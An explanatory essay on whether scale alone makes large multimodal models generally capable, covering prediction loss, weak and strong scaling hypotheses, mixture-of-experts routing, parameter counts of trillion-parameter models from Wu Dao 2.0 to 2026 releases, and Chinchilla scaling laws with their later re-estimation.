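# Trillion-parameter multimodal models and whether scale alone produces general capability

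## The claim that scale produces general intelligence

Large language models are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Since 2021 several laboratories have built models with a trillion or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. Many of these models, from the Chinese system Wu Dao 2.0 onwards, take in images as well as text, and companies now run them as agents, which act in steps and observe the result of each action. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that size is the main source of their intelligence, and that enough of it would produce general intelligence. The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a radical form of the claim on the page *scaling hypothesis*: intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe the opposing view that ability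 depends more on algorithm design than on brute force, and that faulty testing explains many of the reported breakthroughs.

### How a model learns by prediction

Suppose a text consists of only two sentences, "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog saw the cat", repeated in random order. A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts. Here each word is one token, though in a real model a token may be a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. A very simple model could predict the next word from the latest word alone, using a grid with one score for each pair of a word and a possible next word. The text has four different words, so the grid holds 16 scores. These scores are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

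At the start all 16 scores are equal, so after "the" the model gives each of the four words a probability of 25%. Say the next word is in fact "cat". The prediction error on that token, which researchers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer: −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The training algorithm then nudges up the score for "cat" after "the", nudges the others down, and moves on to the next token. After many repetitions the grid gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, and the loss at those points has fallen to 0.69. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. It has gone from 4 to 2, as if the model had been choosing evenly among four words and now chose between two.)

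The small grid can do no better, because "the" alone does not determine which animal comes next. A grid that uses the last three tokens needs 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 parameters and does better. The next word after "cat saw the" is always "dog", so the loss there approaches zero. The prediction for the first animal in each sentence stays at 50% even with more parameters, because nothing earlier in the text determines it. Real text also has some loss that adding parameters cannot remove, but nobody knows how much.

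A neural network replaces the grid with layers of multiplication and addition that use the same parameters for every context. Adjusting those parameters on one sentence therefore changes the predictions for others, including sentences that have never occurred. Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge body of data. Nobody has to label the data, because they already contain the right answers. To check that a model has done more than memorise, developers measure its loss on data held out from training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss describes only the pretrained model (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It does not depend on the reinforcement learning that usually follows, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

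Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four. The formula counts only active parameters because some designs leave most of their parameters unused on any given token. A model with ten billion active parameters that trains on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations.

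### The weak hypothesis and the strong one

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split the scaling hypothesis in two. The weak scaling hypothesis concerns only prediction error. As developers use more compute for training, the loss on held-out data falls along a power law, L = aC⁻ᵏ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and k are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. They cite values of k between 0.07 and 0.35 across tasks in vision, language and audio. Halving the loss takes about seven times the compute when k is 0.35 and about 20,000 times when k is 0.07.

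The strong scaling hypothesis is that general cognitive ability rises with scale and that new abilities appear as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the argument linking the two hypotheses the compression hypothesis. A model cannot predict unseen text from memory, so training pushes it towards compact summaries of the regularities in its data. According to this argument, the most compact summary of a body of text is a model of whatever produced it: the people, their beliefs and the things they were describing. A network that predicts well enough would therefore have to contain something like a simulation of the world, which would give it these abilities.

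The steps of this argument are not secure. Statistical learning theory connects good prediction with simplicity, but the technical sense of simplicity is disputed, and a function can be simple in that sense without simulating anything. In the cat-and-dog text, the grid of 256 numbers predicts the second animal perfectly but contains nothing that anyone would call knowledge of cats. Researchers have found some evidence of world models in real networks. One network trained on the board game Othello contained a representation of the board, and its moves depended on that representation. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept this as progress but add that hardly anyone has studied how much complexity large models develop during training.

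Loss is also an average, so it can hide gains in rare skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that networks learn many separate skills, some useful far more often than others, and that larger networks learn more of them. In this account, each skill arrives in a small jump, and the jumps add up to a smooth curve. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and mastering it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0002. That change is too small to see on a graph, but it matters to a user who needs the skill. Developers also usually draw held-out data from the same kinds of material as the training data, so a low loss shows that a model can handle new examples of familiar material. Its ability to handle unfamiliar material has to be tested separately.

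In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki compared models' losses with their abilities. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation data. GPT-4, which could make productive use of written reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose only from 37% to 47% between the first of these models and the last. This association fits the strong hypothesis but does not show that lower loss caused the improvement in ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked how much of it merely reflects everything about these models improving at once.

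Kaplan's December reply to Pachocki includes comparisons between models with nearly the same loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the losses and the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. So loss does not determine capability. But OpenAI trained neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 to reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss of the two, scores ten points higher. Both observations fit Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

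Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that nobody can refute the strong hypothesis as it stands. The weak hypothesis would be false if loss stopped falling while compute grew, but no comparable result could refute the claim that some new ability will appear at some point. Pachocki's essay lends this objection some support, since Pachocki forecasts further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but admits to not knowing what they will be. The objection has less force against a more modest version of the hypothesis, that scores across a broad range of tests rise, on average, as loss falls. That version is testable, provided people can agree on the tests.

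### Three readings of "scale alone"

People who argue over whether scale alone is enough often have different experiments in mind.

On the *parameters-only* reading, developers add parameters but keep the same data and method. Headlines about trillion-parameter models suggest this reading. With the toy text, going from 16 parameters to 256 helped, but a grid of 65,536 that looked back seven tokens would gain nothing more, because there is nothing more to learn from the text. Real text is far richer, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that the laboratory DeepMind also found diminishing returns from putting more compute into parameters and less into data, or the reverse.

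On the *fixed-method* reading, parameters, data and compute grow together while the learning procedure stays the same. Scaling laws describe this experiment. Branwen's formulation seems closest to this reading, since it includes "diverse experiences" as part of scale.

On the *open-method* reading, developers spend more compute on pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of answering, and researchers improve the methods as they go. The field has developed this way, so its history is hard to use as evidence for any narrower reading. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* quotes estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these made a twelvefold annual gain, of which algorithms supplied about 40%. The share from algorithms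 may have grown since. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. And thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. From GPT-5.3 onwards the pretraining loss was falling again.

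Better methods do not necessarily change how steeply compute requirements rise with quality. Forethought argues that if each step up in quality needed exponentially more compute before a year of algorithmic progress, it still does afterward, although the starting point requires less compute.

The open-method reading is too broad if it counts every new idea as scaling, because a sceptic who thinks new ideas are necessary would then have nothing to deny. It keeps some content if it includes only general methods that turn extra compute into better results, and excludes knowledge that experts build in by hand for individual tasks. Even then, the answer may well differ between readings. Someone could reject the claim about parameters, suspend judgement on the claim about a fixed method, and accept that compute plus better methods will produce general intelligence.

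### What would count as general capability

General capability here means competence across many kinds of task, including kinds absent from the model's training, though the field has no agreed definition. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions of general intelligence into four families, based on breadth of tasks, transfer between tasks, a list of capabilities, or a single unifying mechanism, and finds that none works by itself. Generality is also a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts an older scheme that has only "narrow" and "general" with a newer one that has five levels. A system at the lowest level masters a single game but cannot transfer its skill even to closely related games, while one at the highest level can do every cognitive task a human can.

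Breadth is the easiest part to measure. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines it formally as reaching a set level of performance, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, on a task drawn at random from a stated range, where δ is the share of failures one will tolerate. The result then depends on who chooses the range. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its range from the psychology of human intelligence. It compares models with a well-educated adult in ten domains, each worth 10%, and gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%. Both models date from before 2026. Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. Because OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between the two models, this broadening is evidence about the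 open-method reading but provides little evidence about the other two.

Gains in many domains, including ones nobody had targeted, would be evidence for general capability, while a domain that stayed near zero as the total score rose would be evidence against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin would be cautious about using human tests at all. In people, scores on different reasoning tests rise and fall together, which is the reason for thinking that the tests measure one underlying thing. Nobody has shown that the same holds for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, but it remains unclear whether passing a test means the same thing for a model as it does for a person.

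Transfer is a stricter requirement. *The Relativity of AGI* says that experience on some tasks must improve performance on new ones, which rules out what it calls a "bag of independent skills". Practice in mathematics and programming would provide evidence of general capability if it also made a model better at planning a journey or reading a contract, and evidence against it if only mathematics and programming improved. However, the paper draws the new tasks from the same range as the practice tasks, so a system could meet its condition and still fail on a kind of task outside that range.

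Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task does not by itself show intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce as much skill as desired. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability to learn, so their skill is evidence of that ability. A machine may have reached the same level by a method that doesn't work for other tasks. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system started with and how much experience it has had. On this view, a model shows evidence of general capability if it does well on problems with few precedents in its training data, or learns a new task from a handful of examples. Performance that rises and falls with the amount of similar material in training is evidence against general capability.

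Very broad training makes it hard to judge whether scale produces general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* warns that a system with broad enough pretraining could merely simulate the learning of new tasks. This distinction may not matter in practice if the training covers everything users ask for. Chollet accepts skill as a perfectly good measure when the specified task is all one wants, but argues that it fails when a system must handle situations its makers did not plan for. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a model is learning a new task or relying on what its training covered, because the leading laboratories rarely publish what their models trained on.

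## How a model reaches a trillion parameters

The trillion-parameter models whose designs are public use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If a network used every parameter to process every token, making it ten times larger would require ten times the arithmetic to train it on the same data. A mixture of experts avoids most of that increase. The model's total parameters are all the ones it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process a single token. Headlines usually give the total, which is often 20 to 30 times the active number.

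### Routing a token

A large language model is a stack of several dozen layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, has 384 experts in each of 69 layers. It uses eight per layer for each token, according to vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a guide to running the model. Any division of labour between the experts develops during training rather than being assigned by the developers.

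When a token reaches one of these layers, the model represents it as a long list of numbers, x. In DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, the list has 7,168 entries. The router stores a list of the same length for each expert. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives that expert a score for this token. It then keeps the few experts with the highest scores and converts their scores into positive weights, which usually add up to one. Only the selected experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

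y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, pᵢ is its weight, and the sum covers only the selected experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and uses two per token. The router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, so it selects A and B. A common way to get the weights is to raise e to the power of each selected score and divide each result by their sum, which gives A a weight of 0.73 and B a weight of 0.27. If A's output were the number 10 and B's the number 2, the layer's output would be 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 2 = 7.84. (Real outputs are lists of numbers as long as x.) The layer doesn't run C or D for this token, but it may for the next. A router can score image patches the same way it scores pieces of words, and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 sends both through one pool of experts.

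The weights allow training to adjust the router together with the experts. Raising A's weight from 0.73 to 0.74 would change the output slightly, so the training algorithm can calculate whether the change would have lowered the prediction error. But each expert is either selected or not, and because C did not run, the algorithm cannot measure how well C would have done.

### Keeping the experts in use

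That gap in the information causes the design's best-known failure. At the start of training, the router's scores are nearly random, so some experts receive more tokens than others by chance. Training adjusts those experts more often, so they become more useful and their scores rise further. In the worst case, a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the rest never become useful. The model then performs like a much smaller one, although its parameter count is unchanged.

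An uneven load also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips. In MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an even load would send each expert 8/384 of the tokens, or 1,000 from a batch of 48,000. If one expert received 5,000, the chips holding the others would sit idle until it finished. Google's Switch Transformer, an early trillion-parameter model, capped the number of tokens per expert and let the surplus skip the expert layer, so those tokens got less processing.

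Google also added a penalty for uneven load across experts to the prediction error. For N experts, the penalty is proportional to N × Σ fᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, this expression equals 1 when the load is perfectly even and 4 when the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. The developer has to choose the penalty's weight. If it is too low, the load stays uneven, and if it is too high, the router spreads tokens around even where that makes the predictions worse.

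DeepSeek's V3 model introduced a way to avoid this compromise, and *DeepSeek V4*, a summary of the newer model's design, reports that V4 still uses the method. Each expert has an offset, which the system adds to its score only when selecting experts. During training, the offset falls for an expert with too many tokens and rises for one with too few. In the four-expert example, an offset of −1 on B would lower its selection score to 0, and the token would go to A and C instead. The weights in the formula still come from the original scores, so the offset affects which experts run but not how the layer combines their outputs.

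*DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that a fixed rule, rather than a learned router, assigns tokens to experts in V4-Pro's first three layers, where V3 had ordinary dense networks. Training cannot shift a fixed rule towards a few experts, but the rule ignores context, so the word "spring" goes to the same experts whether the text is about water or the season. In the later layers, which have learned routers, DeepSeek changed the function that turns raw scores into weights. The old function, the sigmoid, levels off just below 1, so raw scores of 5 and 10 lead to almost equal weights. The new function, √ln(1 + eˢ) for a raw score s, keeps rising, so the same two scores lead to weights of about 41% and 59%.

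Many designs also have a shared expert that every token uses, so the other experts don't each have to learn the same common patterns. For each token, V4-Pro uses one shared expert and six of 384 routed experts in each layer.

Very large models can also become unstable for reasons unrelated to routing. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at the Beijing company Moonshot AI, describes a change to the optimizer, the procedure that sets the size and direction of each adjustment to the parameters. With this change, the team trained a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, which is a sudden jump in prediction error that can spoil a training run.

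### The arithmetic of total and active parameters

Xiaomi publishes all the numbers needed to estimate what pretraining MiMo-V2.5-Pro took: 1.02 trillion total parameters, 42 billion active ones and 27 trillion training tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, that comes to:

6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with the same total size would use all 1.02 trillion parameters on every token. Training it on the same data would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or 24 times as many. The dense model would probably predict better, so this compares the training computation of two models that are unlikely to be equally good. Experiments can help determine how much the idle parameters contribute to ability.

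The saving does not extend to memory, which must hold the whole model because the next token may need any of the experts. Xiaomi stores most of the parameters in one byte each, so the model takes up about a terabyte. vLLM's guide calls for eight Nvidia H200 chips, whose combined memory is only slightly larger than that.

Each token uses eight of the 384 experts, or about 2%, but 42 billion of the 1.02 trillion parameters, or about 4%. The difference comes from attention and the other parts of the network that every token uses. Let E be the number of parameters in the experts and S the number in everything else, both in billions. If all the experts are the same size, then E + S = 1,020 and E/48 + S = 42, so E ≈ 999 and S ≈ 21. The experts therefore contain nearly 98% of the model's parameters, but only about half of those used for a given token.

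### Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0

Google unveiled the Switch Transformer, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in January 2021, according to the South China Morning Post (2021). It used the simplest possible routing, sending each token to a single expert per layer. On 1 June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Du reported in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (2021) that the academy billed it as the largest pretrained model ever. Global Times presented the launch as a signal of China's ambition to lead the world in AI in *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021).

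Wu Dao 2.0 was also multimodal. Tsinghua University, where project leader Jie Tang was a professor, said it could understand and generate text and images, working from material in Chinese, English and other languages. Analytics India Magazine also listed conversation, poetry, recipes and protein structure prediction among its claimed abilities, and noted that the model was the basis for a virtual student, Hua Zhibing.

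Wu Dao 2.0 came out only three months after the first version. BAAI trained it with FastMoE, a system its researchers had built for the purpose. KDnuggets' *Five Key Facts About Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) lists FastMoE first among the reasons that training could reach this size. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* describes it as more flexible than Google's mixture-of-experts system. FastMoE works with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and runs on ordinary graphics chips as well as on supercomputers.

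The researchers published a paper on FastMoE and released its code, as Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) notes in introducing an interview with Tang and a co-author. This is good evidence that the training system existed and that others could use it, but much weaker evidence about the 1.75-trillion-parameter model itself. There seems to be no comparable paper stating how many tokens the full model was trained on, how many parameters it used per token, or how it performed across a standard set of tests. Without the first two numbers, outsiders can't estimate its training compute. They also can't tell whether the router made good use of the experts, and a model that neglected most of them would have had the same parameter count. Zeta Alpha similarly noted at the time that a parameter count is not a success by itself.

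BAAI did not go on to build ever larger versions. Its next generation, Wu Dao 3.0, came out in 2023 and included openly released language models that were far smaller, one of them with 7 billion parameters. The work at Tsinghua had a longer afterlife through Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of Tang's research group. Its GLM 5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on one composite index until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.)

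### The disclosed models of 2026

By late 2026 several companies had released open-weight models with a trillion or more parameters, and their sizes are much better documented than Wu Dao's. The sizes in the table below come from Alibaba (2026), DeepSeek's model card, Mistral's launch announcement, and Xiaomi. Those for Kimi K3 come from NVIDIA, which hosts the model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Input |
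|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | text, images, video |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | text, images, video |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | text |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 4.1% | text |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | text, images |

Some of these numbers vary slightly between documents. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* gives 1.65 trillion parameters for the August version of V4-Pro. For Mistral Large 4, Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) cites technical documentation giving a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, while news.at's *Mistral Large 4* cites a model card giving 52 billion active parameters. A larger difference is that Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max service accepts images and video, but the downloadable version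 handles only text, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

*Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a trend among very large open models towards more total parameters with only a fraction of them active. DeepSeek's models fit this trend well. R1, released in January 2025, had 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and by V4-Pro the total had grown 2.4-fold but the active number only 1.3-fold. Mistral's total grew by about half from its previous large model, while its active number grew by a fifth. Moonshot instead increased the active number more than threefold between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, while the total grew 2.8-fold, so K3 does more arithmetic per token as well as storing more parameters.

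OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was a dense model with 175 billion parameters, so it used more parameters on each token than any model in the table. But OpenAI trained it on only about 300 billion tokens. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has about a quarter as many active parameters but was trained on 90 times as many tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 22 times the compute. Total parameter counts have not risen much. On paper, Wu Dao 2.0 was already larger in 2021 than three of the five models in the table. Since the 2026 models can do far more than GPT-3 or Wu Dao 2.0 could, parameter counts alone explain little of the progress in between. This history therefore gives hardly any support to the parameters-only reading of the scaling hypothesis, though it is compatible with the two broader readings.

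### What outsiders can infer about closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" explicitly omits the model's size. Outside analysts soon estimated that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion total parameters. People still quote that estimate, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Estimates of a model's active parameters can be far off even when the total is known. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 but before it released the parameters, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gave an estimate of 50 billion active parameters. The real number was more than twice that. The estimate may have come from multiplying the total, 2.8 trillion, by the share of routed experts that each token uses, which is 16 of 896 according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source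 3T-Class Model*. That gives exactly 50 billion, but it leaves out attention and everything else that every token uses. The same calculation for MiMo-V2.5-Pro gives 21 billion, half the true number.

If a company discloses a model's training compute, readers can estimate a loose upper limit on its active parameters. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If one of those models had trained on 27 trillion tokens, the number Xiaomi used, it could have had at most about 620 billion active parameters. More tokens would lower that limit. The total parameter count could be almost anything, because idle parameters add nothing to the compute.

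Price and speed are also commonly used to estimate a model's size, but the two estimates can conflict. More active parameters mean more arithmetic per token, which should make a model more expensive and slower to run. Taboga lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens and Kimi K3 at $15, which would suggest that Fable 5 is larger. But Fable 5 produced 73 tokens a second and K3 only 33, which would suggest the opposite. A company can set its prices by what customers will pay, and it can increase speed by using better chips or serving fewer users on each one.

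## From more parameters and data to lower prediction error and new abilities

Parameter counts explain little of the progress since 2021, partly because prediction error depends just as heavily on the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the two into one formula, which they fitted to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

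L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore reduces only the second term, by 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces only the third, by 18%.

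(OpenAI's recent losses, between 0.76 and 0.99, are well below this E. They come from different data, OpenAI's own program code, and code is easier to predict than general text.)

### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between parameters and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, gave the first influential advice on how to do this. It showed that loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute increase, and it favoured size. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Other laboratories also favoured size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet both were trained on roughly as many tokens as GPT-3, about 300 billion.

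Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. In one set of runs, they fixed compute at nine levels and varied model size. At each level, loss fell and then rose as the models got larger. The smallest models had plenty of tokens but too few parameters to make use of them, and the largest had seen too little text. Two other methods, including fitting the formula, also favoured smaller models and more data.

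"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced its disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. Developers normally shrink the learning rate during training, and the final prediction error is lowest when it finishes shrinking just as the data runs out. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from measurements taken partway through longer ones, which made training on less data look worse than it is. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size grows more slowly with computation at larger scales.

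DeepMind then tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, the same as training Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and averaged 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it did worse on only four and averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter as much arithmetic as Gopher to process each token.

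This was a single pair of large runs, and the models differed in more than size. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer, which had helped in the team's small experiments, and its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test material. The exact margin is therefore uncertain, but these differences are unlikely to have reversed the result, since smaller runs pointed the same way. When the team trained a model with each recipe, using 10²¹ operations per model, the one with 2.8 billion parameters beat the one with 4.7 billion. These results are strong evidence against the parameters-only reading of the scaling hypothesis, because Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used the same compute, but was worse at nearly everything.

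### Where extra parameters stop helping

The published formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). A model with a trillion parameters and the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.89. Even unlimited parameters would leave the loss at 1.85, because the third term shrinks only with more training text. By one of the DeepMind team's estimates, a dense model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21.2 trillion tokens, which would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, over 200 times Gopher's budget. The formula gives that model a loss of 1.80.

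The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) didn't have DeepMind's raw results, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published graph, reading size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The original constants fitted these points badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding did more damage. The paper gives β as 0.28, but the unrounded value was 0.2849, and that difference alone inflates the third term by about 13% for a typical run.

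The new fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table compares the losses that the two sets of constants imply.

| Parameters and training tokens | Published constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 280 billion, 300 billion tokens (Gopher) | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.89 | 1.92 |
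| Unlimited, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 1 trillion, 21.2 trillion tokens | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The conclusion about parameters still holds, but by a smaller margin. With the new constants, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 21.2 trillion tokens would only slightly outperform one with unlimited parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The re-estimate also removes a contradiction in the original paper. If a developer makes a model 1% larger and keeps compute constant by using 1% fewer tokens, the second term falls by about α% and the third rises by about β%. At the best size, these two changes cancel out. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 for the fall and 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046 for the rise, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the original fit implied a best ratio of about 70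 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. With the new constants, both products come to about 0.028 and the best ratio is around 20.

This ratio may change as compute increases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives an optimal number of tokens per parameter proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), where C is the compute. With the published exponents, the ratio rises by about 25% for each tenfold increase in compute, while with the new ones it falls by about 6%. Given the uncertainty in the exponents, a constant ratio is a reasonable approximation.

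*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer billions of requests has a reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer will then take less compute. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives this as the reason that many open models are smaller than they would be under the Chinchilla rule.

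### Scaling laws for mixtures of experts

For a mixture of experts, researchers have to decide which parameters to include in the parameter count, N. Counting only the active parameters would imply that the inactive experts are useless, while counting all parameters equally would imply that adding experts lowers the loss with almost no extra compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues report that Clark and colleagues (2022) found that extra experts helped less as models grew larger. But that study trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have made the extra experts look less useful than they are. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to measure how much more compute a dense model needs to match a mixture of experts. This advantage grew as the share of active parameters fell and as the compute budget rose. In their largest test, both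 models trained on a trillion tokens, and a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while using less than a seventh of the compute.

Adding experts brings diminishing returns. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 compares models that store different numbers of experts for each one they use. To reach the same loss, models that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much compute as those that used one in 48, while models that used one in 32 needed only 1.15 times as much. Idle parameters therefore lower the loss, but by much less than a model's total parameter count might suggest.

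Adding experts also reduces the share of the data that each one trains on. MiMo-V2.5-Pro trained on 27 trillion tokens, but if the load was even across experts, each would have processed only about 560 billion. I don't expect the formula for dense models to hold unchanged for such a model, and no replacement has become standard.

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer uses these laws. The Korean company had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, which fixed its compute budget. Guided by the laws of Tian and colleagues, it raised the number of experts per layer from 192 in its previous model to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion, for a total of 688 billion. It pretrained the model on 8.2 trillion tokens, or about 250 per active parameter. SK Telecom chose a ratio far above Chinchilla's 20 because it prioritized the speed of the finished model over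 the lowest loss for that budget.

### The supply of text

Halving the third term of the formula takes about 12 times as many tokens with the published constants and nearly seven times as many with the re-estimated ones. Xiaomi used 27 trillion tokens, so one more halving would take roughly 180 to 320 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text is around 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. On these numbers, there is enough human text for one more halving but probably not for a second.

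One reply is to use the same text more than once. DeepMind already did this on a small scale when it trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia 3.4 times over. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same data lower the loss almost as much as new data would. After that, each pass helps less, and eventually repetition adds nothing. Repetition could therefore stretch the supply about fourfold, which is useful but not enough to halve the third term.

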